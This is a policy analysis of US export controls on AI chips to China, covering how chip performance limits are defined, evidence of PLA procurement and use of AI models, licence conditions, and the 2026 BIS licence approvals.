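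The H200 has the same TPP as the H800 but faster links and memory. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a license until late 2023. The 2026 rule therefore allows sales of more capable chips than those BIS restricted in 2023, and relies on licensing to manage the risk.

### Choosing what to measure

TPP is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but a poor guide to how fast it can generate text. Memory bandwidth is a better guide to text generation speed, but a limit on it can also restrict chips that are too slow at arithmetic to be much use for training. A regulator who worries about both training and text generation has to limit both TPP and memory bandwidth.

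A rule's effect depends heavily on how it combines the limits. In 2022 a chip needed a license only if it exceeded two limits at once, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing whichever property its customers would miss least. Under the 2026 rule, a chip loses the easier review if it exceeds either limit. A designer would have to keep both speeds down, which makes it much harder to design a chip that stays within the limits but still performs well in practice.

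It is harder to decide how the rules should treat arithmetic on short numbers. The B30A, which has half the B300's processing power, exceeds the 2026 limit only because BIS counts 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 can do about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 56,000 and the B30A a TPP of 28,000. At 8 bits, the B300 is about as fast as the B200 and scores 36,000. By that measure, the B30A would score 18,000 and qualify for case-by-case review.

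Counting a chip's highest score makes sense if developers can use 4-bit numbers for most of their work. They increasingly can for inference, where a finished model often tolerates some rounding, but counting the highest score makes less sense for work that needs more digits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize measures of progress that mix 16-bit and 4-bit speeds, because the shorter formats can do less.

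Huawei's chips show the opposite problem. The older Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 12,500. The newer 950DT reaches 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, for a TPP of 8,000. But the 910C cannot use 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the 950DT would be faster for a developer who trains models in that format. The 910C's TPP is still more than 50% higher because the formula gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one.

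Simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile generally takes 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, although Nvidia's chips generally led when each chip was compared at its fastest precision. TPP alone therefore cannot rank chips correctly for both weapons simulation and AI. BIS partly addresses this with a separate rule on supercomputers, which is based on 64-bit speed.

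The supercomputer rule could also cover ordinary commercial data centers. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public whether these would increasingly meet its definition of a supercomputer. A limit for each chip is easier for sellers to apply, because they know what the chip can do but may not know how many others the customer will connect to it.

### Data-center chips and gaming cards

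Gaming cards and AI chips use similar circuits, so a strict density limit would eventually cover ordinary graphics cards. In 2023 BIS exempted chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie gave certain high-end gaming chips as an example of exempted products. BIS said it did not want the density limits to cover more and more such products as technology improved.

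Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was too fast for the exemption, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. An exporter could also sell a faster gaming chip to China by giving BIS advance notice, under the same exception that applied to weaker data-center chips.

The exemption depends partly on what the seller intends, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data center. But these cards are a poor substitute for data-center chips when used for large models. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, a quarter of the H20's, and lacks Nvidia's fast links between chips. It is more useful for small models, which can also have military uses. BIS acknowledged that the boundary was rough and asked for suggestions on how to define a data-center chip more precisely.

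### Compared with what?

People who agree on the H20's specifications can still disagree about whether it is safe to sell, because they use different standards to judge it. The H20 looks weak next to Nvidia's best chips but compares better with Huawei's 910C, which has less memory bandwidth. A company could also train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on it.

BIS has used different comparisons to justify its chip controls. In 2022 Kendler said the United States should no longer try merely to stay ahead in advanced chips but should keep "as large of a lead as possible." In a 2023 rule, BIS told a commenter that its product controls covered key items that China needed but did not make itself. It justified the rule's new limits on the grounds that the chips could be used to train advanced AI with military applications. The January 2026 rule set the more modest aim of keeping China's advanced computing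 from exceeding American capabilities or supply in a way that would harm national security.

The comparison also determines which way the limits should move over time. If the goal is a large American lead, a fixed limit becomes stricter as American chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best American chip would go from about 3.5 times as fast as the H200 to about 7 times as fast in less than a year and a half.

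If the goal is to withhold what China cannot make, the limit should rise as Chinese chips improve. Huawei's planned Ascend 960, for example, is expected to have a TPP of about 16,000, roughly the same as the H200's. If Huawei could make enough of them, denying China an equivalent chip would achieve little. The House Select Committee on China has proposed a rolling technical threshold that follows this approach. Its weakness is that officials have to judge what Huawei can actually produce.

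If regulators base a chip's performance limit on what a military task requires, they might have to lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests. A chip that was too weak in 2022 to train a model that would be dangerous in military hands may be good enough a few years later.

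A task-based limit is the hardest to calculate. One commenter told BIS that Chinese weapons mostly use older, Chinese-made chips, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS accepted that some weapons do not need the most advanced chips, but said those chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. This is a reason to control advanced chips in general, but not a basis for choosing between limits of 2,400, 4,800 and 21,000. Those numbers seem to be based more on existing products. The 4,800 limit is just under the A100's score, the density limit of 5.92 is just under the A100's 6.0, and the 21,000 limit is just over the MI325X's score.

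When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology." Few people on either side would disagree, but those changes include faster American chips, better Chinese chips and better algorithms, and not all of them are reasons to loosen the limits.

### Does every limit produce a chip that fits under it?

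Critics of performance limits can point to the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D, all of which Nvidia designed to fit the rules. Some were very useful to Chinese buyers. Chip designers can use any published limit to work out exactly how much performance to remove. Limits also become less effective as AI methods change. DeepSeek learned to work around slow links between chips, and reasoning models made inference more valuable soon after BIS had restricted arithmetic performance.

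Defenders of the controls can reply that the 2023 revision did what BIS wanted. It covered the A800 and the H800, and Nvidia had to cut performance far more to make another legal chip. A chip under the limit is a failure of the rule only if it can still be used for what the rule was meant to prevent.

This reply is convincing for training, where a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to replace one H800. It fails for inference, because after BIS tightened the rules, the best chip China could buy without a license was faster than the previous best at generating text for a few users at a time. A memory limit could have prevented this, and BIS's 2026 definition shows that such a limit is feasible.

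The delay in closing each gap in the rules did more damage than the gap itself. BIS took a year to cover the A800 and about 17 months to cover the H20, and new limits do not disable chips that a customer already owns. Officials could reduce the delay by reviewing each redesigned chip before it ships, as BIS did for weaker data-center chips by requiring 25 days' notice. That requirement did not cover the H20, because its scores were too low even for the weaker category.

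The 2026 rule requires Nvidia to sell the same product to Americans, which more directly reduces the incentive to design chips around export limits. A company gains little from removing one capability to satisfy an export rule if it must then persuade American customers to buy the weakened chip. The drawback is that China gets a complete chip, without the deliberate weaknesses of the H20.

BIS has also considered limiting how buyers can use a chip rather than how fast it is. In 2023 it asked for comments on hardware that would let a group of up to, say, 256 AI chips work together at full speed but limit communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. That would make it very hard to combine thousands of chips to train a large model. It would do less to restrict inference, because 256 chips are enough to run most models, and separate groups can serve separate users.

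Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe a more flexible approach, in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip could verify or restrict what the chip does. They still expect regulators to need performance thresholds to decide which chips should carry this processor. They consider such thresholds feasible but always imperfect, and recommend monitoring and renegotiating them. They also warn that existing commercial security designs would often be too weak, because their makers did not build them to withstand a government that physically possesses the chip.

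## What does China's military do with AI, and does it depend on American chips?

The PLA is trying out AI for almost every kind of military work, from translating documents to controlling groups of drones. It calls its goal "intelligentized warfare," which AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) describes as building AI into weapons, command, targeting and logistics. The Pentagon believes China is still developing the concepts and capabilities to fight this way, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

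These uses vary widely in how much computing they need, so American chips could matter a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

### Military uses ranked by computing need

| Military use | Computing it needs | Does a data-center chip matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model from scratch | Thousands of linked chips for weeks or months | Yes, in large numbers |
| Simulation and weapons design | Anything from a few dozen chips to a supercomputer | Yes, if it is fast at 64-bit arithmetic |
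| Cyber operations | A few servers to crack passwords, many more to run large numbers of AI agents | Often, though gaming cards can do some of the work |
| Running large models for planning and intelligence | One server for a single unit | Yes, but a few are enough |
| Recognizing targets and steering aboard a drone | A small, low-power processor | Only to train the software beforehand |

Training a large model is the only one of these jobs that always takes thousands of chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, so a military laboratory with 16 chips of that speed would need about 20 years to repeat it. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, because it fits in the memory of one server with eight H20s. Those eight chips would cost about $96,000 at the Institute for Progress's average price.

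In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought computing services for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. The contract required at least 24 A100s, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). Simulation often depends on 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia slowed on the H800 but not on the H200, so the H200 improves on the H800 by much more in such simulations than in AI.

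The PLA has sought AI chips for some cyber work that does not involve AI. In January 2024, a Beijing unit of its cyber force sought four servers with A100 chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking tool, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Hashcat tries huge numbers of possible passwords in parallel. Any fast graphics chip can do this, including a gaming card, because it doesn't require large memory or fast links between chips.

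A data-center chip draws too much power to be useful aboard a small drone. The H20 draws about 400 watts, not counting the server around it. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that combining sensor data, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced computing, but that several uses of computer vision may not. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favors strict controls but concludes that they would not endanger all of China's military AI ambitions.

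Data-center chips can still help build the software that a drone or satellite system uses. According to an October 2025 Reuters investigation, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent that June for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had used A100s to train the model.

### What the PLA wants from AI models

The broadest evidence comes from requests for proposals, in which PLA units ask companies to bid for work. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to identify objects in sonar data, predict political unrest from news and social media, or make deepfakes.

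Most of these were small projects with deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably testing ideas. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether any of the products worked or entered service. Their "AI-related" category is also broad and includes virtual reality and data storage. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual ones because of their sensitivity, so outsiders would find it hard to check their interpretations.

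That sample ends just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, looked at notices on a PLA procurement site over six months of 2025 and found dozens that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny part of what the PLA was buying. The Reuters investigation covered hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders that specified DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

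Some of the requests are plainly for military operations. McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, analyzes thousands of PLA documents from the previous three years. It describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." Another request was for a DeepSeek model to use in "psychological attack" and propaganda.

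Evidence of actual use is thinner and mostly concerns less alarming work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) wrote in March 2025 that the PLA was using DeepSeek for non-combat duties, including work in military hospitals. The Select Committee later listed the hospital work among its evidence that DeepSeek served the PLA. This work shows that the PLA will adopt a civilian model quickly, but it is little evidence of how the PLA uses AI in weapons. A more relevant case is Cheung and Lau's report that a senior engineer at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in May 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek in its research.

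Chinese researchers' claims about these systems also warrant caution. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this. Other Chinese researchers wrote that DeepSeek was small enough to run on drones, although DeepSeek's V3 model takes up 671 GB. Experts at a PLA artillery academy thought R1 was too big for small vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3, but the two models are the same size. They may have meant the much smaller models that DeepSeek also publishes.

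More seriously, the academy's experts objected that DeepSeek sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice about targets. Defense research institutes also complained of unpredictable delays and of tests too small to be reliable. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption is still at an early stage but expect it to continue.

### Did those models need American chips?

The link between a weakened American chip and China's military is clearest for DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia sold H800s legally, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them and published the result. Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek use the chips more efficiently, according to company records that the Select Committee obtained. PLA units then asked contractors for systems built on DeepSeek's models, so no chips had to be sold to the military.

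The PLA can depend on American chips to train a model and still run it entirely on Chinese hardware. One of the biggest PLA contracts that Cheung and Lau found went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company that advertises Chinese components and relies mainly on Huawei processors. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek because it can do advanced reasoning on Huawei's weaker chips.

It is less clear how much worse off the PLA would have been without V3. The Chinese startup Zhipu has since released a model trained on Chinese chips, according to Bresnick. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report on Chinese AI to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The PLA can also use American models that anyone may download. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study that draws on patents, Recorded Future judged it very likely that the foreign models used in Chinese military intelligence included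 some from Meta and OpenAI.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures, using DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made the 70B model by further training a version of Meta's Llama. Meta, a US company, had trained Llama on its own chips, so stopping chip sales to China would not have kept Llama from the PLA.

Controls also cannot take back a model that is already public. They can limit what the PLA gets from Chinese developers only by delaying future models or making them worse. The size of that effect depends on how much those developers still need American chips for training. McFaul and Bresnick consider the effect important because commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, are developing the country's best models.

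### Does the PLA buy American chips itself?

PLA units have certainly tried to. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the largest study of the subject. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, went through over 3,800 purchasing records that China's military and government bodies produced between 2019 and 2025. More than 540 named a particular chip model:

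| Nvidia chip | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Weakened version of the A100, controlled since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Weakened version of the H100, controlled since October 2023 |

Military and government buyers apparently sought the A800, a weakened version of the A100, at more than twice the original's average rate while Chinese resellers could stock it openly. WireScreen says the A800 accumulated its 70 records during the roughly twelve months when it was legal to sell. The A100 has 177 records since its release in 2020, or about 32 a year. Interest in AI was also growing quickly while the A800 was on sale, so legal availability may not explain all of the difference.

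There is less evidence about the H20 and H200. McFaul and Bresnick cite a July 2025 request for a server with H20s, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system" of unspecified purpose. Baptista found that Northwestern Polytechnical, a university on the Entity List since 2001, spent 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) in October 2026 on two H200s for its management school. The records do not show whether the chips came from a licensed shipment or a smuggler.

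Renting was much cheaper than buying. In January the same university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of one of the management school's chips. WireScreen also found a 20-million-yuan agreement for the PLA's logistics force to rent GPU time from a commercial supplier. A military customer that rents never takes possession of a chip, so inspectors have no shipment to stop.

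Patent applications suggest that researchers with military ties still use Nvidia hardware heavily. Reuters looked at two years of applications by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons," a group of universities with a history of defense research. It found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not establish when the A100s reached China, so the researchers could have bought them before the 2022 controls.

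### What a procurement record proves

Most of the published evidence concerns military units' requests for products and choice of suppliers, rather than delivery or use. The records in WireScreen's study show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips on the military's terms but do not document final delivery, as The New York Times noted. John Costello, who wrote the study, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

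Such claims grow stronger as people repeat them. FDD Action's June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, said restricted American chips "have been found in Chinese military systems." One of the two articles it cited was the Times report about procurement records.

Awards are better evidence than requests that the military obtained chips. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista. Hundreds of attempts over seven years also probably produced at least some chips. But some attempts failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research arm of the Cyberspace Force, had to advertise some orders again after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Costello estimated that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its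 technical requirements and using less conspicuous suppliers.

Public records can also understate purchases. They leave out classified contracts, and military units often asked for servers from approved Chinese brands with Nvidia chips inside. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), which covers Chinese universities and research institutions, found that restricted chips are often buried in large orders for many products. Nobody can reliably calculate the PLA's total stock of American chips from these documents, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess its scale.

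### Is military demand too small to matter?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips, a remark the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) later quoted against him. Huang argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American technology, because Washington might cut it off or tamper with it, and that the PLA does not need Nvidia's chips to build up its forces. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare."

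Procurement records show that PLA units kept seeking American chips after the export controls made them expensive and hard to get, which contradicts the claim that the PLA does not want them. One likely reason is Nvidia's software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed that software among the areas where China still trails, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The Times suggested that some buyers may also have wanted to copy the chips or study them for weaknesses.

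The PLA may want American chips, but Nvidia has a better case that it doesn't need them. The orders described in detail are mostly for dozens of chips. If each of the 540 records that name a model had been for 100 chips, the total would be 54,000 over seven years, about 7% of the 750,000 newest-generation chips that Bresnick expects Huawei to make in 2026 alone. The PLA could probably meet that demand from Chinese production if it had priority over commercial buyers, or from the roughly one million H20s already in China by April 2025.

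At least one order was much bigger. The National University of Defense Technology awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers, the largest in WireScreen's study. If each server has eight chips, as is common for AI work, the cluster would have about 3,800, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. That would be enough for serious research, but a small fraction of Huawei's annual output.

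Critics reply that modern AI needs far more computing power than these orders would provide. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate in June 2026 that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale," because developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Rizzo made a similar point while arguing the other side, saying that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the PLA had asked for far fewer.

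For running models, the critics' reply is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the PLA wanted 10,000 AI agents working at the same time, each using a model the size of Qwen-2.5 72B and keeping 32,000 tokens of its own work in memory:

- 8 × 96 GB = 768 GB of memory in a server with eight H20s
- 768 − 72 GB for the model = 696 GB for the agents' work
- 696 ÷ 10.5 GB per agent = 66 agents per server
- 10,000 ÷ 66 = 152 servers, or about 1,200 H20s

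That is around 0.1% of the H20s in China. Huawei's 950DT has more memory, so fewer would be enough. This estimate counts only memory, and a larger model or agents that read long documents would need more. Even so, the PLA would have to run hundreds of thousands of such agents before it needed close to Rizzo's 100,000 chips.

The critics are right that training takes a large number of chips, but the PLA does not have to supply them. Chinese technology companies buy the chips and pay for the failed experiments, and the PLA can adopt the finished model for the price of a few servers. Counting only the PLA's own orders therefore misses the training, which is the most expensive part of what it receives. Rizzo's comparison with a 100,000-chip system shows only that the PLA is not buying the hardware to train frontier models itself.

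The PLA's direct demand for chips is small, which also makes it difficult to cut off. An earlier study, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, warned that even a nationwide embargo on AI chips could have serious limitations and might be counterproductive for the United States. A military laboratory that needs 16 chips can buy them secondhand or rent them, while a company that needs 100,000 to train its next model has far fewer sources. Export controls are therefore more likely to affect the PLA by slowing the civilian developers whose models it uses.

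## Can licence conditions keep chips sold to civilian firms out of military use?

Nvidia is not allowed to sell controlled chips to the PLA, so the safety of the legal trade depends on what Chinese companies do with the chips they buy. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in February 2026, "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair*, 2026). Licence conditions can help achieve this when the military wants the chips themselves, but they help much less when it only wants a model that a civilian company trained on them.

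### Four routes from a civilian buyer to the PLA

A civilian firm can resell its chips to a military unit, or to a dealer who supplies one. It can keep the chips and rent the military remote access to them. It can train a model and supply it to the military, perhaps after adapting it under a contract. Or it can publish the model's weights for anyone to download, which lets the PLA use the model without contacting the firm.

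| Route | What the January 2026 rule does about it | How officials might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | The reseller needs a new license, which BIS will normally refuse | Chips go missing from the buyer's data center |
| Rented access | The buyer must screen out military customers | Customer records, or a procurement notice that names the supplier |
| Model handed over | Restricts it if the buyer also rents out computing, and otherwise only if the work counts as a military end use | A contract or procurement notice |
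| Model published | Probably allows it, unless the buyer also rents out computing | The release is public, but the developer may not disclose which chips it used |

A firm that resells a chip can no longer use it, and a firm that rents one to the military cannot offer it to other customers at the same time. The firm gives up almost nothing by sharing an AI model with the military, because it keeps its own copy. A condition attached to an American chip also cannot restrict a copy of the model that the PLA runs on Huawei chips.

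### What the January 2026 rule requires

The January rule makes the exporter certify a list of facts about each sale. Several of these facts have little to do with military use. The exporter must show that American customers have enough of the product, that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for the United States.

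The cap limits a product's shipments to China to 50% of its shipments to American customers, measured by the total processing performance of all units shipped since the product's launch. If Nvidia and AMD shipped all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, American customers would need to have received at least 1.76 million of the same models. The cap rises with American sales and does not restrict which Chinese companies get the chips.

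Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in January that this testing would verify a product's "performance and security," but the laboratory only has to check the chip's technical specifications. It can therefore find out whether a chip is faster than the seller declared, but not who will use it.

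The conditions on users are the ones that matter for military risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No organization on the Entity List may take part in the sale, and none of these barred parties may use the chips remotely. The exporter must also obtain a description of the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, BIS must receive a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

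The rule restricts trained models only when the buyer or end user rents out computing. Such a company may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give barred parties remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. These limits apply to Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large cloud businesses, but not to a developer that keeps all its chips for its own work.

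Read literally, the restriction would stop Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model it had trained on licensed H200s, because publication would give the weights to people not named in the license. But the rule doesn't mention publication, so Alibaba could argue that BIS meant to restrict only private transfers.

BIS restricts resale more firmly than other routes to military use. Baker McKenzie notes that the easier licence review applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to transfer chips between companies within China, or to re-export them there from a third country, still face a presumption of denial.

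BIS relies heavily on others to report whether buyers comply. The Chinese buyer describes its customers to the exporter, which passes the description to BIS, and both companies want the sale to go ahead. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials can inspect a data center in China only if Beijing cooperates. Their best leverage is that they can refuse the next license. That gives a company with large future orders a good reason to comply, but it does little to deter one that has already bought what it needs.

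Ansari (2026) makes this criticism more generally in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Export controls rely on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop barred parties from renting equivalent computing. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

A buyer could comply with every licence condition and still help the PLA. The conditions apply only to the chips sold under the licence, and most large Chinese technology companies also own H20s that they bought without one. Such a company could move its shopping or video service onto new H200s and rent the H20s this frees up to a military contractor. That might break the general ban on military end uses, but it would not break the H200 licence.

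### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

On January 28, 2026, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on the CCP published the letter, which draws on company records that Nvidia had given the committee. According to Moolenaar, the records show that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek extensive technical support and helped it train its models much more efficiently on H800s.

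Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist, operated openly as a commercial company, and looked like "exactly what it claimed: a civilian AI research lab." Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer, and Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of ignoring warning signs. Evidence that PLA units were adopting DeepSeek's models emerged only later. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not foresee this despite so much contact with DeepSeek, its certificates about H200 buyers could become "superficial formalities."

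Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as explaining that it wanted the relationship "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products." The more developers build on Nvidia's chips, the more Nvidia learns about what they need, and the better its software becomes. On military use, Nvidia's position, as Huang and Rizzo put it, has been that the PLA cannot rely on American chips and has plenty of Chinese ones. This responds to the charge that the PLA buys Nvidia's chips, but it does not address Moolenaar's main point, that the PLA benefited from the chips without having to buy them.

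The letter is weaker evidence of how much Nvidia contributed. Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's records as crediting an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and as reporting that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) also attributed the "co-design" phrase to Nvidia. But both the phrase and the figure appear in DeepSeek's 2024 technical report, which was describing DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia employees could therefore have been repeating a customer's published results. The full records may contain better evidence of joint engineering.

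According to other records in the letter, Nvidia proposed packaging one of DeepSeek's finished models as a ready-made product for business customers, and described using R1 to write code for Nvidia's chips. These plans show a close commercial relationship, but they did not help the PLA obtain the models, because anyone could already download them.

### Can anyone tell civilian and military buyers apart?

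Moolenaar concludes that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it "impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities." The policy is to make civilian technology and companies serve military needs, and to move military technology into civilian industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Moolenaar adds that Chinese law compels every organization to cooperate with state intelligence.

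Better screening of chip buyers would not have kept DeepSeek's models from the PLA. DeepSeek published them, so PLA units and their contractors could use them whether or not DeepSeek wanted to help. Military use of the models is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek is a military supplier. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to run a model built on Meta's Llama, and that does not suggest Meta supplies the Chinese military. Even if Nvidia had known everything about DeepSeek's owners, staff and customers in 2023, and had correctly judged it to be civilian, the PLA would still have got V3.

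Officials can recognize many military buyers. Some, such as Northwestern Polytechnical University, are on the Entity List, and PLA procurement notices often name the companies that win contracts. An exporter that reads these notices could rule out some customers.

Companies like Alibaba and Tencent are harder to classify as civilian or military because they sell computing to almost everyone. One department may serve online shoppers while another bids for a government contract, so a single label for the whole company is not useful. A license could instead limit particular data centers and customers, as the January rule tries to do, but its success then depends on the company's own records.

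Moolenaar's point about Chinese law is more persuasive than his point about DeepSeek, because a company can sign an honest certificate and later receive a state order that it cannot refuse. It is unclear how often this happens with commercial computing. In the published procurement records, military customers mostly pay for chips and services through tenders, as other customers do, but a secret order would not appear there.

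Moolenaar also wrote that sales to apparently civilian buyers "will inevitably result in a violation" of the rule's limits on military use. In a case like DeepSeek's, military use without a violation is more likely. A developer that rents out no computing power could train a model on licensed H200s and publish it, and the PLA could then download it, probably without anyone breaking the rules.

He asked the Commerce Department for guidance that would stop barred users from getting the kind of access the PLA had gained from DeepSeek. He wanted strict enforcement "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether." To block this route without ending sales, BIS would have to forbid buyers from publishing models trained on licensed chips, and it would need to know which chips were used to train each model. A company that also had H20s and Huawei chips in the same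 data center could say it had used those instead.

### The companies BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, Mast released normally confidential licence records that show how BIS applied the rule from December 2025 to May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gave the exact number as 879,868. The approved chips were H200s and MI325Xs.

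| Buyer on the Pentagon's 2026 list | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9% |

All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it says work with or for China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official who studies technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" that the four accounted for more than 30% of the chips. He doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved licenses with "little scrutiny."

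According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, which is a partial defense of the approvals. The timing cannot explain all of them, however, because Tencent, the largest of the four, had first appeared on the list in January 2025.

A bigger reason is that the January rule does not mention the Pentagon's list. It excludes military end users, organizations on the Entity List and people under certain sanctions. BIS could approve Tencent without breaking its own rule, as long as it did not consider Tencent a military end user. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department were applying different tests to the same company, which is hard to defend as policy. The Pentagon's list also complicates Moolenaar's claim that nobody can tell buyers apart, since the Pentagon had already classified these companies as military.

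Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, defended the process, saying that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and so was not approving everything "willy nilly." Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and BIS said that several agencies take part in such decisions. But the approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, since exporters can ask for far more than they expect to get. Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report on the documents. BIS approved 150,000 of them, which is about a third of the request but still a very large order.

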